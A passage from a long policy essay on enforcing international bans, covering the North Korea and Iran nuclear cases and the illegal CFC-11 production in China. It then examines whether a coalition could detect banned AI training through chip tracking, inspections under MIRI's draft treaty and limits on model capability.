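Peh and Park argue that the treaty worked in North Korea's case, because it is meant to expose violations and other bodies have to enforce it. That seems fair for the plutonium, which inspectors detected within months of gaining access, but they missed the uranium programme because the deal kept them away from it. The great powers still had well over a decade's warning before the first test, but they had no response whose consequences they were willing to accept. A central authority would have had the same difficulty, since it would also have had to risk a war in which North Korea could strike Seoul.

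### Iran

Iran has belonged to the treaty since 1970. It began secret work on uranium enrichment around 1985 and later bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a second nuclear site at Arak, and inspectors then confirmed both. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, before it started operating.

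Enrichment is hard to police because a country can lawfully do most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind needed for reactor fuel and bombs. To make reactor fuel, a plant removes about 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175, or 4 per cent. For a bomb, it removes another 167, leaving 7 in 8. If the uranium is already 60 per cent enriched, the plant has to remove only about 4 more atoms to reach that level.

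In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for 15 years. It also shut down about two-thirds of its centrifuges and kept no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that these limits increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to a year. The aim was to give other countries enough time to detect an attempt to make a bomb and respond before it succeeded.

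Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily. They also monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so Iran would have needed a secret supply chain to run a secret plant. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission could order it to open the site within 24 days. The order required five of the commission's eight votes, and the United States and its European partners together held five.

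The deal also let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. If a party to the deal formally accused Iran of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not protect Iran as it had protected Syria. Baruch had wanted in 1946 to stop vetoes from shielding violators, and the deal did this in Iran's case without taking away anyone's veto.

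The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018, considering it too weak and too short, and restored American sanctions. The deal's designers had planned carefully how to punish Iran, but they gave the other members no practical way to punish the United States. After a year Iran began to exceed the limits openly. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

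On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again declared Iran in breach, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. That September, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and more attacks hit nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

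Inspectors can now see very little of Iran's nuclear program. In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Nobody outside Iran has been able to account for its highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

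The IAEA and Iran blame each other for the loss of monitoring. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Its ambassador to the agency says that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

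Grossi is right about the law, because Iran is still a member of the treaty. But the ambassador also has a point, since inspectors could measure the uranium until the bombing began. The attacks surely delayed Iran's programme, but they also gave Iran a stronger reason to hide what was left, because an enemy could use a report of the uranium's location to decide where to bomb.

The table compares how long it took to discover the main breaches in both countries with how long the UN took to impose sanctions. Some starting dates are approximate.

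| Breach | From start to discovery | From discovery to UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's secret plutonium | 3 years (1989–1992) | 14 years (1992–2006) |
| North Korea's secret uranium enrichment | About 5 years (late 1990s–2002) | 4 years (2002–2006) |
| Iran's secret uranium enrichment | About 17 years (1985–2002) | 4 years (2002–2006) |
| Iran's breaches of the 2015 limits | Days (2019) | 6 years (2019–2025) |

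The best inspections cut the delay in detecting violations from years to days but did not speed up the response. Governments had time to respond slowly because it takes years to build the plants and make the material for a bomb.

### A coalition of two?

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains why the United States and the Soviet Union enforced the same ban despite being enemies. Until the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. Coe, in the reviews of Miller's book, argues that this would have led the Soviet Union to arm its own allies in return. Neither superpower would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed their protection.

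Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a superpower that lets a friendly country get the bomb gains 3 points against its rival but loses 2 points of influence over that country, while the rival loses 3. If only one superpower does this, it gains 1 point overall. If both do, each also loses 3 points from the other's move, so both end up 2 points worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the two superpowers could escape it because each could see which countries the other was helping and respond in kind.

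The theory combines two common views of the treaty, that it is a bargain most states like and that it is a cartel run by the strong. The superpowers could coerce a few states but not dozens, so the treaty depended on most states complying willingly. These states were willing because they expected the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman support this with evidence from the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, though earlier studies had not found this.

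Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman emphasise the superpowers' bad experiences with newly armed allies, France for the Americans and China for the Soviets. Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), gives more weight to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States and its fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that is right, a comparable deal on AI may have to wait until both the United States and China feel threatened by an unrestricted race.

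The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence both for the power of a coalition and for domination by a few states. Neither superpower could compel the other, yet they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons through decades of hostility, so a coalition without a single controller did succeed. But to a country like Taiwan, the arrangement must have looked much more like a central authority. American dominance became more obvious after the Cold War. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions.

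The collusion also barely restricted the superpowers themselves, which kept their bombs and built tens of thousands more after the treaty took effect. A ban on dangerous AI experiments would have to restrain the United States and China first, and the treaty is almost no evidence of whether they would obey. It is better evidence that two rivals who had already agreed to stop their own experiments could keep most other countries from continuing theirs.

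### What the arrangement costs

The rules are unequal and unequally enforced. The regime has no formal system of enforcement, so the states that punish others nearly always choose whom to punish (Kaplow 2015). In 1980, for example, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Its Secretary of Defense said it still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, let its members sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India, which still hasn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

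States have also used force without UN authority. In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building. The Security Council authorised neither the 2025 strikes on Iran nor the 2026 war. Iran says that an attack on the first day of that war killed 168 students in their classrooms. Because the United States has attacked Iran twice but left nuclear-armed North Korea alone, other governments may conclude that finishing a bomb is safer than stopping halfway.

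These disputes dominated the treaty's latest review conference, in April and May 2026. It ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The final draft had dropped any mention of North Korea. The main obstacle was a paragraph about Iran, including a line that it could never acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that the United States had apparently insisted on mentioning Iran's programme. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage.

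The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty's legal obligations still apply, and its members will hold the next conference in 2031. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia and China joined Iran in blocking even an agreement on how to run future reviews. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the ban depends on the great powers working together against violators, that split is more worrying than the lack of a final document.

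## How was a secret breach of the ozone treaty ended?

Governments have rarely discovered a secret breach of an arms treaty and ended it quickly without force. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. From about 2013, somebody was releasing thousands of extra tonnes a year of a gas the treaty had banned. Scientists reported this in May 2018, and by the end of 2019 global emissions were back to their earlier level.

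### How the treaty works

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production, and they later turned the cuts into a ban. Every country has now joined the treaty.

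Rich countries had to give up CFCs by the mid-1990s and developing countries by 2010. Rich countries also pay into the Multilateral Fund, which helps factories in poorer countries switch to other chemicals. China makes more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other country and has received the largest share of the money, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024).

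The treaty also makes it expensive for countries to stay out. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to work towards banning imports of products containing CFCs. A non-member was exempt from these restrictions only if it proved that it was following the treaty's rules.

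Trade restrictions like these get stronger as more countries join. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 points but loses it 0.2 points in trade for each member. With 30 members, the country is 4 points better off outside. With 60 members, it is 2 points worse off, so it joins, and every country still outside loses a little more trade. The ozone treaty could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined, so outsiders had a lot of trade to lose from the start. This is probably one reason why Barrett's prediction that large treaties achieve little did not hold for the ozone treaty.

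Members that break the rules get gentler treatment. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), a member that suspects another can send its evidence to the secretariat, and the accused country has three months to reply. A committee of ten members then looks for an "amicable solution". The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The full membership decides what to do. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken by a meeting* (1991) gives its options, ranging from technical and financial help to cautions to suspending a country's rights under the treaty.

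Countries sometimes report their own breaches. In 2025 Israel admitted that its 2024 consumption of a later group of chemicals was 4.33 tonnes, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.6. UNEP records that the committee noted Israel was working on a plan to return to compliance. Self-reporting works for governments that want to comply, but it was not designed to catch secret factories.

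### A gas that fell too slowly

CFC-11 is one of the most common CFCs, and manufacturers used it mainly to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still held more than a million tonnes of it. Because this gas leaks out over decades, scientists expected emissions to continue but gradually shrink.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. Rough arithmetic shows how they could estimate emissions from this. Around 2016 the atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11. Since the gas lasts 57.5 years on average, about 90,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year,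 so emissions must have been adding about 67,000. The same method gives about 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012, so annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter.

The rise did not prove that anyone was cheating, because changes in high-altitude winds can also affect how quickly the gas breaks down. Montzka had discussed this at a conference in 2016. The team simulated the winds and found that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate, but that winds alone could not explain the rise. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north. Leaks from old foam seemed an unlikely explanation, because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years.

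Measurements at an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. Autumn winds brought air from there with high levels of industrial pollutants, and after 2012 that air began to contain extra CFC-11 as well. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

### Finding the source

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, investigated who was using the gas. It contacted Chinese companies online, bought chemicals and had them tested. EIA published *Blowing It* (2018) that July, less than two months after the scientists' paper. It reported that eighteen companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam, and that traders said most of the industry did the same because CFC-11 was better and cheaper. EIA estimated that the resulting emissions were 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, which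 could explain most of the increase.

CFC-11 was only about $150 a tonne cheaper than the legal alternative, which some firms kept "just for show" when inspectors came, according to Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). The alternative had become more expensive because China began to phase it out in 2013, as it also harms ozone, though less than CFC-11 does. The treaty's later restrictions may therefore have helped revive a chemical it had already eliminated. Stricter building standards had also increased demand for foam.

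In May 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues) confirmed the location with measurements from two stations much closer to China than Hawaii is, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The team used weather data to simulate how pollution had travelled to the stations. Some of the scientists explained in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

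That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and nobody has located the rest. The two stations could reliably detect emissions only from a part of China with about 35 per cent of its population, and few stations covered the rest of Asia, Africa or South America. Some of the missing emissions may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

The breach's start date is also uncertain. Emissions rose noticeably from 2013, which implies that detection took about five years. But according to UNEP, experts advising the treaty's members concluded that secret production had started around 2007 and totalled 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes by 2019. If they are right, detection took about 11 years. Most of the gas would have gone into foam and stayed there, so little would have reached the air at first.

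### What China did

At a meeting of the treaty's members in Vienna in July 2018, China's delegate denounced EIA's report as "baseless accusations" drawn from unreliable sources. China said it had followed up on 19 companies and found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, while the other ten cases were still open. But it accepted the scientists' paper. This is an advantage of published measurements. Anyone could check how much CFC-11 was in the air, whereas the United States may rely on intelligence it won't release when it accuses China of a nuclear test.

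Other members wanted action. Samoa's delegate said that small island states' efforts would be wasted if the big producers didn't comply. Japan hinted that it might be difficult to keep paying as much into the Multilateral Fund if countries that benefited from it were still making CFCs. In November the members asked the secretariat to consult the fund about how to respond to illegal production, which could lead to financial penalties or extra help, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

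By then China had started a crackdown. By its own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), officials inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. They destroyed two secret CFC-11 factories, one behind a seafood workshop near the North Korean border, and destroyed a third in May 2019. Police arrested several suspects. Manufacturers set up a hotline that offered up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production.

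China also targeted the main ingredient, carbon tetrachloride. Only 16 companies in the country produced it, as a by-product, and they were much easier to watch than thousands of small foam makers. From June 2019 officials watched all 16 every day, and the companies had to install meters to record their output.

Emissions fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated that they dropped by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below the average for 2008 to 2012. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall since 2014–2017, though the uncertainty was large. The drop came before the pandemic, so the pandemic's economic slump didn't cause it. In a statement from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the affair "a major test of the Montreal Protocol", which the treaty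 appeared to have passed.

China's enforcement probably did much to end the breach, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The last two secret factories found with any finished CFC-11 had about 43 tonnes between them, while the treaty's experts thought secret production was 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, according to Cooling Post, a trade news site. Officials therefore never found most of the producers, who may have stopped because they feared getting caught. Some may have stopped even earlier, because emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018.

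Emissions also may not have fallen as far as they should have. Without secret production, they would have kept shrinking after 2012 as less gas remained in old foam. Montzka and colleagues estimate that emissions in 2019 were 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above that level. Some of the excess would have come from illegally made foam, which will keep leaking for decades.

The members never formally blamed or punished China. Yang reports that one delegate was alarmed that people outside the treaty's institutions had caught the breach. The members have since tried to improve their own monitoring, and in 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess sites for new stations. China increased its penalties for illegal production that year, but it is under suspicion again over another gas, HFC-23, whose emissions have been higher than expected.

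### Would the same approach work for AI?

Independent scientists detected the ozone breach, campaigners investigated it, and the Chinese state stopped it. Other governments only had to persuade China to enforce its own law. This mixture of publicity, technical help and patience matches the approach Chayes and Chayes describe, although Japan's remark about money shows that the pressure wasn't entirely friendly.

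Enforcement worked partly because the ban was being broken by companies that the Chinese government had no wish to protect, so officials could raid their factories. An AI ban would have the same advantage against a company that defied its own government. But if the Chinese government had been running the CFC factories, the treaty's committee would have needed the government's invitation to visit them. A coalition would need some other way to stop a government's secret AI project.

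The Chinese government also had very little to gain from the cheating. Even if illegal producers sold 70,000 tonnes a year, a saving of $150 a tonne would total only about $10 million, roughly what China earned from exports every two minutes. Foam makers could switch to other chemicals and stay in business. AI companies could likewise keep selling their existing models, but no legal alternative would give a government the military or scientific lead it might expect from superintelligence. Something like the Multilateral Fund could share the benefits of permitted AI with countries that are behind, but it would do less to satisfy a country that thinks it is about to win.

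The breach was detectable because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so measurements on a mountain in Hawaii could pick up emissions from factories in China. Computation leaves no such trace in the air, though a large training run uses a lot of electricity.

The biggest difference between AI and CFC-11 is how much delay the world can tolerate. In the simple two-state game, one state had to discover the other's cheating within 18 months for the ban to hold. The ozone treaty survived a delay of at least five years because the cheats gained little and the damage built up slowly. Montzka and colleagues calculated that if the reductions lasted, the secret production would add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere. In five years, a developer could train several generations of AI models.

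## Could a coalition detect a banned AI experiment?

Nobody outside a data centre can see what its chips are calculating. But developers have trained the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Running that many chips takes a large building and a lot of electricity. Spies, satellites and customs officers can look for all of these, though this works less well the smaller the training runs the coalition has to catch.

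### How many chips does a banned run need?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The treaty would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about three times that for a model it released in 2024.

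Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about two and a half times what many developers got from it in 2024. Their figure is higher because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chip does faster. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take one chip about 11,700 days. The table shows how long the run would take larger groups of chips, and how easy Scher and colleagues think those groups would be to find. The power figures allow 700 watts for each chip and another 700 watts for cooling and other equipment.

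| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kW | 117 days | 32 years | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

Training at MIRI's threshold is small enough to hide. A hundred H100s fit into about a dozen servers and draw as much power as 120 American homes. A small office building could house them, and it would look ordinary in satellite images.

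The largest runs are easier to detect, though perhaps not by much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most advanced, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer with Anthropic's methods could therefore train such a model on 10,000 H100s in under four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of about that size or larger, so some frontier training may already be close to the limit of what outsiders can detect. Newer chips make detection harder still, because Nvidia's B200 does more than twice as much work a second as the H100, so a cheat would need fewer than half as many.

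A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. Today a model that took two years to train would be obsolete before it was finished, but if a ban had stopped everyone else, the cheat could take that long without falling behind.

A developer could also split the run among several sites. MIRI's treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because inspectors would struggle to find them all and few individuals own that many. Seven sites with 15 chips each could in theory finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 111 days. But chips that train a model together have to keep sharing their adjustments to its parameters. For a model with 90 billion parameters, one set of adjustments is about 180 gigabytes, which takes 24 minutes to send over a fast office connection of one gigabit a second. Chips in the same building can share theirs every few seconds. Researchers have found ways to share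 much less often, though this makes training less efficient, and the treaty would ban further work on such methods. It would also count chips that work together over a network as one group, so splitting the run would be illegal, but the coalition would still have to detect it.

### What would MIRI's inspectors do?

The United States and China would lead MIRI's proposed coalition, which would have a shared inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body. Each country would have 120 days to put every group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, into a declared site. Large data centres could keep their current locations and owners. Governments would list the chips by serial number where possible, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

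Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, using cameras, power meters and visits. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Developers could train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved it in writing. The developer would first have to show its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The upper limit for retraining an existing model would be 10²³ operations. Runs below 10²², about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need no permission.

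The treaty would also forbid research into more efficient training and better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do such research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This may be practical because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Anyone who reported a violation would be entitled to protection from retaliation and to asylum abroad with their family.

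A country that received a challenge inspection would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much slower, since a host can keep inspectors outside for days. A cheat could still erase its files in minutes, but it would struggle to remove a hundred chips unseen.

The weak point is that every member of an executive council would have to approve the inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a strange rule for a treaty meant mainly to reassure them about each other. Under the chemical weapons treaty, no country can block an inspection by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, suggests,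 as a partial remedy, presuming that a country is cheating if it won't cooperate. That would at least discourage refusals. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other.

### Can inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run at MIRI's threshold in three hours, so a coalition would need to know how chips are used as well as where they are. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check chip use, which they call layers. Each could in principle catch a violation without the others.

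| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of what it runs | A dishonest supplier could tamper with it | No |
| Taps on network cables | A device compares the data passing between chips with the owner's account | The best versions need new hardware | No |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total work done and repeat parts of it on their own computers | A cheat may design work to fool the test | No |
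| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff may be few and loyal | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie well | Mostly |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Yes |

The three methods that are more or less ready all depend on people, and their effectiveness is the hardest to estimate. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified with the other three, but developers have yet to build or test many of the devices. Until they do, a determined state could probably evade detection. The methods are also meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so they would do little to detect a hidden group of 100 chips.

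The sensors would have to be very accurate to rule out a banned experiment. A site with 10,000 H100s can do about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of those, the other 5 per cent is more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for four banned runs. The owner could do that much by secretly using every chip for 72 minutes a day. To rule out even one banned run, inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 per cent of the operations. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants.

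Most of the permitted work would be inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three standards for checking that chips are doing inference. Its author would be confident that checks meeting any one of them would substantially slow secret training. Inspectors could account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a training run kept losing its progress, or recompute the chips' answers closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards.

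Cruder methods could work sooner. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could slow it greatly by unplugging the cables between racks, while leaving many ordinary services running. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can walk around a data centre, question its staff and review its digital records would already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. That seems right for a company whose government wants the inspections to succeed, but it is less convincing for a government laboratory whose staff have all been coached to give the same answers.

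Better chips could eventually do much of this work remotely. Scher and colleagues, using an earlier estimate by other researchers, expect secure monitoring features to take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips might take another year or two, while waiting for new chips to replace the old ones might take four. They had seen no significant progress in the year or more since the original estimate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check compliance, so governments have a good reason to pay for developing these features before they negotiate.

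### Chips that nobody has tracked

New chips should be fairly easy to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs to print them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory these processors need. China is building its own supply chain, but the factories are large, and inspectors could watch them too.

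Chips already sold are more of a problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls. Even 100,000 H100s, if gathered in one place, could do 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. The Chinese government could probably find most of the smuggled chips if it wanted to. But the United States couldn't use ordinary sales records to check whether China had declared them all, and China would have similar doubts about American chips.

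The coalition would need to find nearly all of the chips, because the danger depends on how many remain hidden, even if they are a small share of the total. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s and declared 99 per cent of them, the other 50,000 could still train a frontier model in under a month. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records with power data, interviews, sting operations and rewards for people who hand chips in. They expect governments to register groups of 10,000 or more chips on the first day and groups of 100 by about the hundredth day, but they expect groups of 16 to take until the second year.

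Time would help the coalition a little. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret stock would shrink unless the cheat could replace the chips that failed.

### Better methods and smaller experiments

The cheat's remaining chips would also become more useful. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If a fifth of the hidden chips fail every year but training methods become three times as efficient, the rest can still do 2.4 times as much training as the year before.

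At that rate, a model that takes four months to train on 10,000 H100s today could be trained in the same time on about 41 of them in five years. The coalition would then be looking for hardware that fits in a few cupboards rather than a large industrial building. To keep up, it would have to cut its compute threshold by two-thirds every year, and MIRI's threshold from 2025 should already be down to about 3 × 10²³. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

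Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave almost two years' worth of improvement by itself. Another such discovery could make a threshold obsolete before anyone could renegotiate it.

The pace may have increased this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, looks at how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026 the models have improved about seven times faster on this measure than they did from 2022 to 2025. The measure alone can't show whether larger runs or better methods caused the acceleration. If better methods account for much of it, the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year is too low.

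MIRI's treaty would ban research as well as large training runs. But researchers usually try a new method on small models first, and each trial may need only a few chips for a few days. An inspector looking for large clusters of chips would miss these trials. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

The coalition would have to rely on someone inside a secret project to reveal it. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, Stigler's calculation about leaks implies that a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, while a project with 20 people has an 18 per cent chance. The Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests that the real chances may be even lower. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, which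 will make leaks less likely.

A secret discovery is not usually dangerous until somebody uses it to train a powerful model. As long as that training needs thousands of chips, the coalition has a second chance to catch the cheat, though each discovery it misses makes that chance smaller.

### Permitted work on the same chips

Training and inference are getting harder to tell apart. In the second stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and most of the computation goes into these attempts, which look much like answering customers' questions. Slower cables may therefore hinder this kind of training less.

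Developers also get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments were writing laws on the assumption that ability comes from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. MIRI's threshold counts reinforcement learning but not the computation a model uses when it reasons.

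Automated AI research is the hardest case to detect, because power readings can't show whether an AI agent is inventing a better training method or repairing a shop's website. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much just by running. But Leicht and Singer report that researchers now find their models do help build better ones. A ban would therefore have to cover what the models are working on.

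Reading the AI agents' work could reveal a banned experiment. AI companies already screen some of what their models do, for example to catch users who want to make biological weapons. But letting foreign inspectors read everything would expose customers' private data, trade secrets and perhaps military plans. This is an especially severe case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security.

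### Could the limit be on ability instead?

If the number of operations is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, the coalition could try to limit models' abilities directly. In late 2026, the leading American developers began to discuss how to measure those abilities.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment, and its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the fragments that come next. If it always gives the right fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Formally, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct fragment.

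Developers would agree on a perplexity that no model may go below until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set a new limit. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

A limit on perplexity is attractive because better methods don't make it obsolete. A developer that finds a way to reach that perplexity with a third of the computation still has to stop there.

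Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity is easy to game, misses much of what makes a model capable, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

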